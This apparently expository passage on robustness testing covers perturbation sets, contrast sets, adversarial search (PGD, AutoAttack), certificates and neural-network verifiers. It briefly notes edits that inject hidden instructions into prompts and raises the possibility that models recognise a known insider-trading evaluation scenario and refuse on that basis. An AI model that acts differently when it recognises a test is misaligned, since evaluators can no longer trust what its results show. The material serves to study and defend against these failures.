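Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in whether each model answered correctly into variation between questions, because some are harder than others, and variation between versions of the same question. The second kind made up roughly half of the total for most of the models with downloadable weights. They ran each version only once, so some of this may be variation between identical runs, and they treat the figure as an upper limit on the effect of the edits.

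Tests on programming tasks show how much an edit's validity depends on the task. When an automated edit split words in the instructions, models copied the stray spaces into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the code failed to run. A reader would ignore such a space in a history question, but in a programming task the user might want it there, so the edit is much harder to defend as harmless.

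### Asking people who have not seen the original

The correct label for many texts can't be calculated. Whether a film review is favourable, for example, depends on how people read it. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) therefore asked people to label texts that automatic attacks had altered to fool language models. Five people labelled each text, and it passed only if at least four chose the original label.

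About 90% of the altered texts were left out of the final collection. Wang and colleagues' summary attributes this to changed meanings and confused readers, but in their breakdown, 60–80% of the texts were removed before anyone read them, because they failed to fool other models or had too many changed words. Of the rest, 30–40% were removed because readers disagreed with each other and 20–30% because readers agreed on a different label. So the 90% figure doesn't show that nine in ten attacks changed the meaning, though readers did reject at least half of the texts they saw.

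Disagreement among the readers also doesn't prove that an edit changed anything, since people may disagree about the original too. As with images, mixing in unaltered texts would help show whether the edit caused the disagreement.

These attacks date from 2021, and a careful paraphrase by a current model is probably much better. The finding still matters for interpreting older results. If an attack turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, the model is right to change its label, and a test that counts the change as a failure makes the model look less robust than it is.

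### Measuring each edit separately

In *perturber*, Tran (2026) offers a public catalogue of 68 edits in 11 families and measures how often each family preserves meaning. These rates can help developers who use dozens of edits decide which ones to check most closely. The catalogue is also meant to let researchers apply identical edits, since "typos" may mean quite different things in different studies.

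Tran used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether the original and edited texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning. The model judged the meaning to be the same in every pair where the edit changed the layout, the style of dates and quotation marks, or the padding around the text. It did so in 74% of pairs with edits to words, such as synonyms and typing errors. As a control, Tran included edits that add hidden instructions or otherwise change the task, and the model judged the meaning to be the same in only 15% of those.

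Tran's 74% is much lower than the 99.8% that Romanou and colleagues report for word edits. One reason is that Tran's judge compared meanings, while theirs checked whether the question still had the same answer. An edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing the answer. Another reason is that Tran used only six original texts, far too few for reliable percentages, as he acknowledges.

The judge could also be wrong. In one of Tran's examples, an edit changed "What is the capital of France" to a question that begins "Why did the capital of France", and the judge marked the meaning as unchanged. Tran also measures how many characters changed, to guard against a judge that approves everything because the texts are nearly identical. That check doesn't catch this error, because the wording did change.

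For a system that makes decisions, the most important check is whether a rewording changes the correct decision. A rewording that changes the tone of a loan application but not the correct decision belongs in the perturbation set. When nobody can calculate the correct decision, people have to judge it for the reworded case without seeing the original. Knowing how often each type of edit changes the correct decision helps decide where they should focus, since synonyms need far more attention than line breaks.

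The list should also say whether edits may be combined. Romanou and colleagues tested one small model on inputs with pairs of edits and found that some pairs cut its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single edit. The order of the two edits also mattered.

### When the wording may be evidence

In medicine, people can disagree about whether an edit is harmless even when they agree on what it changed. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways they considered clinically irrelevant and compared the advice that language models gave before and after. The researchers used 61 summaries of cancer patients, with a question from each patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, where a patient's sex matters. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med,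 a medical model.

Another program read each reply and recorded whether it told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource. The advice on managing at home changed the most. The table shows how much more the advice changed than it did when the researchers asked about the unaltered message again.

| Edit | Advice on managing at home changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
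|---|---|---|
| Patient's gender swapped | +7.8 points | +5.1 points |
| Gender removed | +7.4 | +3.3 |
| Hesitant wording | +9.8 | +2.3 |
| Dramatic wording | +12.9 | +5.9 |
| Exclamation marks | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Typing errors | +7.0 | +1.8 |
| Extra white space | +6.4 | +3.1 |
| All lower case | +6.0 | +4.6 |
| All capitals | +5.4 | +2.9 |

The second column uses clinicians' answers, which were available for 60–80% of the cases. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, although more patients who needed care were told to stay at home. In simulated conversations about 1,333 other cases, where the models had to name the disease, accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points. When the question was whether to see a clinician, the edits harmed the advice to women more than the advice to men in most comparisons.

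Extra white space gives a doctor no information about an illness, so decisions that flip because of it are faults. Dramatic wording is harder to judge. A small language model wrote the dramatic versions, which were 10–15% longer than the originals, so some may have made the symptoms sound worse. The researchers checked the rewrites by hand but list the use of a language model as a limitation.

Hesitant wording is a deeper problem because it may itself be evidence, even if the rewrite is perfect. A patient who writes "I think my chest might hurt a little" may have milder pain than one who writes "my chest hurts", or may just be anxious or polite. Gourabathina and colleagues cite research linking a less certain or more emotional tone to differences in how patients are perceived and treated, but clinicians' reactions don't show whether tone ought to matter. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares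 models with clinicians under changes of gender, style and format, and warns that some forms of a case may hide or play down clinical information. If so, different advice may be correct.

Medical evidence can settle much of this dispute. Researchers could take patients with the same recorded symptoms and compare the final diagnoses of those who wrote hesitantly with those of patients who wrote plainly. If the results are the same, hesitation belongs in the perturbation set. If they differ, clinicians have to decide how much weight to give hesitation, and whether it would be better to ask the patient a question than to guess from the tone.

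Changing a name or gender can also leave the case the same because the law forbids the decision from depending on it. This applies even if the change affects many words, as swapping "he" for "she" throughout a letter does. It also applies if the characteristic is useful for prediction. A name may help predict whether someone will repay a loan, because names are correlated with income, but a lender still can't use it if the law forbids that. Legislators, courts and regulators decide which characteristics are off limits, and the developer's task is to include the swaps in the test.

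Whether a characteristic should affect a decision depends on the decision. A patient's sex should not affect advice about a sprained ankle, but it can be essential to advice about pelvic pain.

Evidence and law won't settle every dispute about whether a rewording changes the case. The organization responsible for the decisions should settle the rest, preferably after hearing from the people affected. It should do this before the test, because a developer who has already seen the flips has a reason to declare the inconvenient ones legitimate.

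### Edits that must change the answer

Testing only with edits that leave the case the same can't reveal whether a system ignores the text. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), researchers reworded a published scenario that tempts an AI system into insider trading. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B committed no violation in 27,000 trials. The models may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or their training may have taught them to recognize this scenario and refuse. More rewording would not distinguish these explanations. A small edit that makes the trade legal might, because a model that only recognizes the scenario would probably still refuse.

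*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general method. A *contrast set* is a group of slightly edited versions of one test case, most of which have a different correct answer. In one example, the claim that schools should require uniforms becomes the claim that schools should ban them, so an argument against the original claim supports the edited one.

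Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set as any sample of the inputs $x'$ with $d(x,x') < \varepsilon$, together with their true answers. They don't define $d$ for text, but let experts judge what counts as a small but meaningful edit. A program that could reliably push a case across the true boundary would usually need to be able to do the task already. Tramèr and colleagues found the same difficulty with images. The experts work without seeing any model's answers, so that the edits don't just target one model's weaknesses. Most edits took them one to three minutes.

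The strictest score is *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. On film reviews, the accuracy of BERT, a leading model of the time, fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edited reviews, and its consistency was 77.8%. On reading questions that involve numbers, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and its consistency was 39.0%. The edited film reviews were not simply harder, since people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. On another set of reading questions, though, people's score fell from 95.2 to 88.4.

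A poor score shows that the model's boundary is in the wrong place. The experts can try only a few of the possible edits, so a good score doesn't show that the boundary is right. The same is true of tests with harmless edits.

A model's moral judgements can show excessive invariance, changing too little when a rewording changes the case. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes 30 short scenarios in which changing a few words makes a large moral difference. The researchers asked 374 people to rate the behaviour from −4, extremely unethical, to +4, extremely ethical, with each person seeing either the original or the reworded versions. On average, the rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. In one scenario, someone had campaigned to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners". Changing "wrongfully" to "rightfully" lowered people's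 average rating from 2.6 to −1.35 and the model's from 3.86 to 3.81.

A model that treats the two campaigns as equally good has clearly missed the difference between them, although some of the reworded scenarios are rather odd and the average opinion of 374 people isn't a correct answer in the way that a sum is. The larger Llama 3.1 moved by 1.18 points, so the fault was more severe in some models than in others.

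Newer models can also react to the wrong things. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares how changes to 20 scenarios shift the choices of people and models. GPT-5.1's shifts barely correlated with people's (0.03 to 0.11, depending on the kind of change), while the older GPT-4o-mini's correlated at 0.28 to 0.50. Some models reversed their choice completely when the scenario mentioned "sleepless nights and anxiety". Twenty scenarios are too few to rank models precisely, but the results show that a model's response to an edit also needs to be in proportion to it.

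### Sorting nine edits to a benefits claim

Suppose an agency pays a rent allowance to tenants who have no paid work and whose household income is below $1,500 a month for one person or $2,000 for two. A claimant writes: "My name is Maria Lopez. I lost my job in March and I am not working. I rent an apartment, where I live with my son. Our income is $1,850 a month." The correct decision is to approve the claim.

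| Edit | Effect on the decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "$1,850" becomes "1,850 dollars" | Must not matter | The amount is the same |
| "apartment" becomes "apartmnet" | Must not matter | Any official would understand it |
| "Maria Lopez" becomes "Peter Novak" | Must not matter | The law bars the agency from judging people by their names |
| The whole letter is in Spanish | Must not matter | The agency accepts claims in Spanish, and a bilingual official has checked the translation |
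| "Our income is" becomes "I think our income is about" | May matter | The true figure could be over $2,000 |
| "I live with my son" becomes "my son stays with me" | May matter | If the son lives elsewhere, the limit is $1,500 |
| "not working" becomes "not working regularly" | May matter | The claimant may have occasional paid work |
| "not" disappears from "I am not working" | Must matter | People with paid work don't qualify |
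| "a month" becomes "a week" | Must matter | The income is now about $8,000 a month |

Whether a rewording leaves the case the same depends on what else the agency knows. If it has the family's bank statements, "I think" no longer adds anything, so that edit leaves the case the same. Changing the name does so only if the new name also appears in the agency's records. If the name is Peter Novak in the letter and Maria Lopez in the records, an official should find out why.

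A system that approves all nine versions has no flips on the four harmless edits, but it also approves the two claims that it should refuse. A system that refuses those two and the Spanish letter gets both required changes right but flips on one of the four harmless edits. The agency needs separate error counts for the harmless edits and the required changes to see what is wrong with each system. It should leave the three doubtful edits out of both counts, because neither approval nor refusal is clearly a mistake there.

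The agency also has to check the finished letter, not only the separate edits. Changing "a month" to "a week" by itself must alter the decision, but if "$1,850" also becomes "$427", the family's income is practically unchanged and the claim should still succeed.

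## Testing for flips and proving that none exist

Once someone has decided which changes should not affect a decision, the next step is to check whether any of them flips it. Random tests take little effort but give the weakest evidence. A deliberate search for the worst change is a much more demanding test. A proof that no change causes a flip is the strongest evidence, but proofs can take a long time and often cover only very small changes.

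### Random sampling

Suppose a lender takes one application, draws 3,000 random errors in the stated income, and sees no flips. If each draw has a probability $p$ of flipping the decision and the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 random draws of the input produce no flips, the lender can say with 95% confidence that the flip probability is below about 0.1%. Three flips would raise that limit to about 0.26%. Making the 0.1% limit ten times smaller would take ten times as many draws, again with no flips.

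The draws have to be independent. If the lender wants a flip rate for all its applicants and tries 30 errors on each of 100 applications, it also makes 3,000 runs, but on only 100 people. If 2% of all applicants are borderline, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 is, in which case trying more errors on the same applications would find no flips.

The limit also applies only to the kind of change that the lender sampled. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six mild changes to CIFAR-10 photographs and ran the altered photographs through four networks. Saving the photographs as compressed JPEG files flipped 21.7% of the decisions. Brightening them by 10% flipped only 2.8%, although this changed the pixel values about twice as much.

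Testing random changes reveals almost nothing about rare worst cases. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers and lies at a distance of 1 from a flat decision boundary. A change of length 1 straight towards the boundary is enough to reach it. A random change of length 10 goes mostly in other directions, and typically moves the image only $10/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.18, towards the boundary or away from it. Fewer than one such change in 50 million reaches the boundary, so a test of 3,000 would almost certainly miss it.

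### Searching for the worst change

An attacker can do far better than chance by using the network's *gradient*, which gives the effect of a slight increase in each input value. Mądry points out in the lecture slides *Machine Learning* that attacking a network takes nearly the same calculation as training it. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

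The standard search is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and a limit of $\varepsilon$ on each pixel value, it works like this:

1. Start from a random image within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or outside the permitted range.
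5. Repeat from step 2.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the update rule

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big[\,x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(x_t, y)\big)\big]$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the pulling back. Kalita and Singh used ten steps of $\varepsilon/4$ each. Without step 4, a value could end up two and a half times as far from the original as the limit allows.

The search works because many tiny effects add up. Suppose each of 3,072 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, affects the margin at a rate of only 0.01 per unit. If the attacker moves every value by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the margin, the margin falls by $3072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255$, or about 0.96, enough to erase a margin of 0.9. If each value instead moves by the same amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the margin typically changes by less than 0.02.

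Finding a flip this way proves that one exists for that image, but the search can fail even when a flip exists. The share of test images that the network gets right and the search fails to flip is therefore only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

The search can fail when the gradient gives it no direction to follow. Model B, the lending model, has a score that changes in steps at round incomes. If the score is completely flat between the steps, the gradient there is zero, even for the applicant whose approval turns into a refusal when the stated income is one dollar lower. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. It can make a fragile system look robust, whether or not the developer intended it.

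AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining four different searches. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one looks for the smallest change that causes a flip, and one tries random changes without using gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers, Croce and Hein, retested more than 50 defended models in 2020. They measured a lower robust accuracy than before in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

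AutoAttack's scores are also upper limits. Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models. He also describes a defence that cleaned images with a randomized image generator before classifying them. The defence's apparent robustness collapsed when other researchers calculated the gradients correctly and repeated the random cleaning often enough.

### A certificate from limited sensitivity

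A certificate covers every input change up to a stated size, including changes nobody has tried. The simplest kind needs a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. This limit is a constant $L$ such that when the input moves by a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, the list of scores moves by a Euclidean distance of at most $L\varepsilon$.

Let $\gamma$ be the margin. For a flip, the leading score has to fall by some amount $a$ and a rival has to rise by some amount $b$, with $a + b \ge \gamma$. Because $a$ and $b$ are changes to two entries in the same list, $a^2 + b^2$ can be at most $(L\varepsilon)^2$. The sum $a + b$ is then largest when the two are equal, which makes it $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$. So no change can flip the decision if

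$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

If the scores, taken together, change by at most 2 units per unit of input and the margin is 0.9, the safe distance is $0.9/(2\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.32. Kalita and Singh prove the underlying inequality and show that no factor smaller than $\sqrt{2}$ works in general. If we knew only that each score separately changes by at most 2 units, the margin could shrink by 4 units per unit of input, and the safe distance would be 0.225.

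This certificate doesn't show that a larger change would cause a flip. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls such methods conservative because they either prove that no flip exists or give no answer.

A useful value of $L$ is hard to find. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a value for the worst case, in which every layer amplifies the same change as much as it can. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, $L$ is 1,024, and a margin of 0.9 guarantees a safe distance of only about 0.0006. The real safe distance may be hundreds of times greater. Developers who want this kind of certificate therefore usually train the network to keep $L$ small, as Leino and colleagues did for their network with a "no answer" class.

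### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying a different system built from the original one. Their method, *randomized smoothing*, adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. If the leading answer gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up a share $p_B$, no change with a Euclidean length below

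$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result of the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal number falls with probability $p$. When there are only two answers, the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

With noise of 0.25 and a 90% vote for "dog", the guaranteed distance is $0.25 \times 1.28$, or about 0.32. This is the distance for the network that would be easiest to flip while still giving "dog" 90% of the votes. Cohen and colleagues show that this network's boundary is flat and at right angles to the change. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the "dog" side, the boundary has to be 0.32 from the image. Moving the image by 0.32 puts it on the boundary, where "dog" gets exactly half the votes. After any smaller move, "dog" still has a majority. If the vote is only 50% before the move, the image may already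 be on the boundary, so the guaranteed distance is zero.

Nobody can calculate the exact vote of a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. If all of 3,000 noisy copies get the answer "dog", the true vote for "dog" is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, which gives a distance of $0.25 \times 3.09$, or 0.77. The result is a certificate that no input change within that distance flips the vote, with at most a 5% chance that the certificate is wrong. More copies can reduce that chance. The certificate doesn't cover the original network, for which 3,000 draws without a flip are almost no evidence about the worst case.

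The method works with a network of any size or design, and in 2019 it was the only one that could certify decisions on full-size ImageNet photographs. Each certificate requires running the network thousands of times, and accuracy is lower because the network has to classify noisy images.

| Noise | Ordinary accuracy | Guaranteed distance | Right and certified at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
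| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These distances are short. A change of length 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or move 1,000 values by 8 steps each. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value lets all 150,528 values change at once, for a total length of up to about 6.

### Exact verification

An exact verifier either proves that no permitted change flips the decision or finds one that does. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid colliding with another aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. To save memory, its developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles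 and two speeds) and chooses among five answers, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

Each network has 300 ReLU nodes. Each one calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If you knew which nodes output zero, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and a standard method could check a whole range of inputs at once. But 300 nodes have $2^{300}$ combinations. The Reluplex program leaves nodes undecided for as long as it can and splits the problem into two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. After it had split on about 10% of the nodes, the limits it had calculated on the nodes' values were often enough to determine which case applied to each of the others.

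Katz and colleagues tested five inputs on one network, allowing every number in an input to change by up to 0.1 on the network's input scale. For three of the inputs, Reluplex proved that no such change flips the answer. For the other two, it found a flip within 0.05 and proved there was none within 0.025. Larger ranges took much longer to check. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

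Reluplex could also check rules about whole regions of inputs. For example, it proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It also found an input for which one network gave a different output from the original table.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 programs and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 queries in the main track. It calculates upper and lower limits for the network's scores layer by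 layer. If the limits are too loose to settle a query, it splits the problem into cases.

Three programs settled all 186 standard queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes per query. In 2017, Reluplex averaged more than two and a half hours per network on one of the same properties and timed out on 4 of the 45 networks.

The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about it. But some of these queries allowed only one pixel to change, which is a much easier problem than changing all of them. The vision transformers, a newer type of image network, were far smaller, with about 70,000 parameters and an accuracy of about 60%. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 queries about them, for changes of up to 1/255. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200. Ladner and colleagues warn that these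 queries may not expose false proofs, because the team that chose them had filtered out images with known flips. ACT also gave ten wrong results on other problems, which is another reason to treat its perfect score with some caution.

In one set of problems, the designers turned sentences and their rewordings into points in a 30-dimensional space, drew a box around each group, and checked whether a small network gave every point in the box the same answer. Two programs settled all 1,080 queries and found a point with the wrong answer in 662 of the boxes. Such a point may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and a new rewording may fall outside the box, so these results are exact for the boxes but only rough evidence about rewordings.

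Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong result or reported a flip without supplying a valid example of it. The winner had one such failure, and an unfinished program had 955. The runner-up, which its developers wrote mostly with Anthropic's Claude in two months, had none. The organizers want every program to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

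Even a correct method can give a wrong result because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two programs can calculate slightly different scores for the same input and choose different answers. In these borderline cases, the competition accepts a reported flip without penalty if the scores miss the required condition by no more than 0.0001, but doesn't count it as refuting another program's proof.

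### Inputs that nobody has tested

A certificate concerns one input, and next year's applicants will not be the ones in the test set. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) give an example of a decision tree that is robust on 70% of one test set but only 40% of another whose points lie close to the first set's. Their claim that a proof for one input gives no guarantee about its neighbours is slightly too strong for certificates based on distance. If no change shorter than 0.32 flips the decision on one input, an input 0.1 away gets the same decision and is safe from changes shorter than 0.22. This guarantee weakens as the distance between the two inputs grows, and disappears when it reaches 0.32.

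Their solution is to look for regions where the system's answers are stable, without using any test inputs. A program can run a whole range of inputs through a decision tree at once and record every answer the tree can reach. A lender could then check whether a new applicant falls in a stable region, or have the model give no answer outside these regions. The analysis may miss some stable regions, but it won't label an unstable region as stable.

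### Whether perturbation tests add to a model's own confidence

In October 2026, Kalita and Singh tested whether a decision that survives several small changes is more likely to be right. They made six mild changes to each image (rotation by two degrees, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression) and computed a consistency score from the share of answers that stayed the same and how much the model's confidence changed. They compared this score with the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer on the unaltered image.

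The model's confidence was usually a better guide than the consistency score to whether a decision was right. In one group of 16 combinations of network and dataset, a randomly chosen right decision had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 88% of the time. For the consistency score, the figure was 82%, and the extra runs took 8 to 15 times as long. The margin explains most of this. A change flips a decision only if it moves the scores far enough to overcome the margin, which is already available from the model's original output. Among images with similar margins, the scores moved about equally far whether the decision was right or wrong.

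Consistency was more useful when something had corrupted the model's confidence. Kalita and Singh used PGD to alter images by up to 2/255, which often made the network very confident in a wrong answer. The consistency score ranked an unaltered image above an attacked one 83% of the time, while confidence did so only 37% of the time. An attacker who knew about the test could defeat it by looking for wrong answers that were also stable. When such attacks changed images by up to 4/255, the consistency score ranked the unaltered image higher only 9% of the time. However, only 6% of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% of attacks that did not also aim for stability. Consistency also helped with noisy photographs, but only when the researchers could learn from labelled examples of similar noise.

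These results are about detecting wrong answers, so they are no reason to skip perturbation tests when stability itself matters, as it does for a lender who wants to treat applicants consistently.

Kalita and Singh also offer a stability check that needs less computation. They measure how far the scores move under the six changes on 1,000 unlabelled images, set a threshold from the largest movements, and pass any new image whose margin exceeds it. If new images resemble the old ones, the chance that an image both passes and flips is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. At that level, 23% of images passed on average. The guarantee would allow about a fifth of those to flip, but only about one in a thousand did in the experiments. Kalita and Singh call this a certificate, but it is a statistical guarantee about images in general and covers only the six changes, so it doesn't prove that any particular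 image is stable.

### Training against the worst change found

A developer can also use the search for flips to improve the system. Ordinary training chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training makes the loss small after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;\mathrm{loss}(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The program runs PGD on each batch of training images before it adjusts the network. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual. The network learns only from the changes that the search finds, so it still needs testing with stronger attacks or a verifier.

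TRADES, a popular version from 2019, starts from the fact that errors under the worst change are of two kinds:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{ordinary error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of cases that the system gets right but that some permitted change would flip. In the earlier example of a model with an ordinary accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 83%, the robust error of 17% consists of an ordinary error of 5% and a boundary error of 12%. TRADES gives the two parts separate terms in the training loss:

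$$\mathrm{loss}\big(p(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\max_{x'}\,D\big(p(x),\,p(x')\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's list of probabilities for the original image, $x'$ is an altered version, and $D$ measures how much the probabilities differ. The second term doesn't use the correct label, and it is zero for a network that always gives the same probabilities. The first term prevents this by rewarding correct answers. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stability relative to correctness. Talluri notes that with some training settings, TRADES can itself cause gradient masking, which makes a network look more robust than it is.

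### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Figures from Ladner and colleagues show that training a network to be easy to verify can lower its ordinary accuracy by much more than 7.6 points, the average loss Bunzel measured for robust networks on CIFAR-10.

| CIFAR-10 network | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under the worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, adversarial training | 8/255 | 93.7% | At most 73.7%, from attacks |
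| Ladner and colleagues, training for verification | 2/255 | 83.5% | At least 66.0%, from proofs |
| Ladner and colleagues, training for verification | 8/255 | 57.2% | At least 35.5%, from proofs |

In the last row, timeouts explain little of the gap between 57.2% and 35.5%. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image and ran out of time on only 1.3% of the images, so most of the gap comes from real flips that it found. On a wider network trained for changes of 2/255, it ran out of time on 14% of the images.

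Researchers disagree about whether making a network robust has to reduce its accuracy. Mądry's slides present a theorem that for some kinds of data it does. Suppose one feature matches the correct label 95% of the time and is too distinct for an attacker to change. Another 900 features are weak, and each averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is nearly useless alone, but the average of all 900 identifies the class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. A network that withstands this attack must rely on the strong feature, so its accuracy falls to 95%.

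An experiment that Mądry describes suggests that photographs contain features of this kind. His team altered pictures slightly so that a network classified dogs as cats, for example, and then labelled those pictures "cat". To a person, every label in the new training set was wrong. A network trained on these pictures still told ordinary dogs and cats apart 78% of the time, so it must have learned patterns that occur both in the slight changes and in real photographs.

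However, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured wide gaps between classes, which means a classifier could be both accurate and robust. On this view, robust networks lose accuracy because training methods are imperfect. The experiment with the mislabelled dogs doesn't refute this, because it shows that networks can benefit from fragile patterns without showing that they need them. Mądry also cites, in his slides, a theorem that robust classification can require far more training data than ordinary classification. For clear photographs, the loss of accuracy therefore seems more likely to come from a shortage of data or a poor training method than from an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness.

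A lender can face a real conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy. Suppose the correct cutoff is a score of 0.50 and harmless errors can move a score by up to 0.02. If 4% of applicants score between 0.48 and 0.50, 1% between 0.50 and 0.52, and 1% between 0.52 and 0.54, the correct cutoff gives an ordinary accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 95%. Raising the cutoff to 0.52 moves it away from the largest of these groups, so robust accuracy rises to 98%, but ordinary accuracy falls to 99%. More training data would not remove this choice, because it depends on how applicants' scores are distributed.

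## Measuring how often language models change their answer

Most users of commercial language models can see only the answers, so they can't search with gradients or obtain certificates. They can still change a prompt, run it again and count how many answers change. But some answers change even when the same prompt is run again, so users also have to measure this noise floor.

### Subtracting the noise floor

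Suppose an agency uses a language model to approve or refuse 500 claims for a rent allowance, and wants to know whether typing errors affect the decisions. It can find out in four steps:

1. Run every claim twice, unaltered, and count the claims that get two different decisions. Their share is the noise floor.
2. Add typing errors to every claim and run the altered versions with the same settings.
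3. Compare each altered claim with the first run of its original. The share of different decisions is the flip rate.
4. Subtract the noise floor from the flip rate. The result is the *excess*, an estimate of how many flips the typing errors added.

If 30 claims change in step 1 and 55 in step 3, the noise floor is 6%, the flip rate is 11% and the excess is 5 percentage points. More than half of the flips would probably have happened without any typing errors.

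The excess has a margin of error. Suppose 15 claims changed in both comparisons, so 15 changed only on the rerun and 40 changed only with typing errors. The standard error of the excess is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{40 + 15 - 25^2/500}}{500} \approx 1.5\%$$

and the 95% range runs from about 2 to 8 points.

Simple subtraction can also hide an effect. Suppose the model approves a certain claim in 60% of runs as written and in 90% of runs with typing errors. Two runs of the original disagree 48% of the time, while a run of the original and a run of the altered claim disagree only 42% of the time. The excess is −6 points, although the typing errors clearly affected the decision. The agency can avoid this by running the altered claim twice as well and subtracting the average of the two noise floors. Two altered runs disagree 18% of the time, so the average is 33% and the excess is 9 points. If $p$ and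 $q$ are the chances of approval before and after the edit, the calculation is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

which is zero only if the edit leaves the chance of approval as it was.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) also measures the two kinds of variation separately. It calls consistency across identical runs *sampling stability* and consistency across runs that differ in irrelevant details *perturbation stability*, and compares them to two kinds of reliability that psychologists measure in questionnaires.

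### How large the noise floor is

The noise floor, or how often answers change when the input stays the same, depends on the task and the setup. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a language model judged other models' replies, and 2.0% to 21.2% of its verdicts changed on an identical rerun, depending on the setup. When the researchers changed the judge's instructions to describe its work as coding assistance, ordinary variation between runs was about four fifths of the raw change rate. A noise floor measured for one prompt or model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. Subtracting the noise floor isolates the effect of the instructions, but a person whose claim depends on a single run is still exposed to all the variation.

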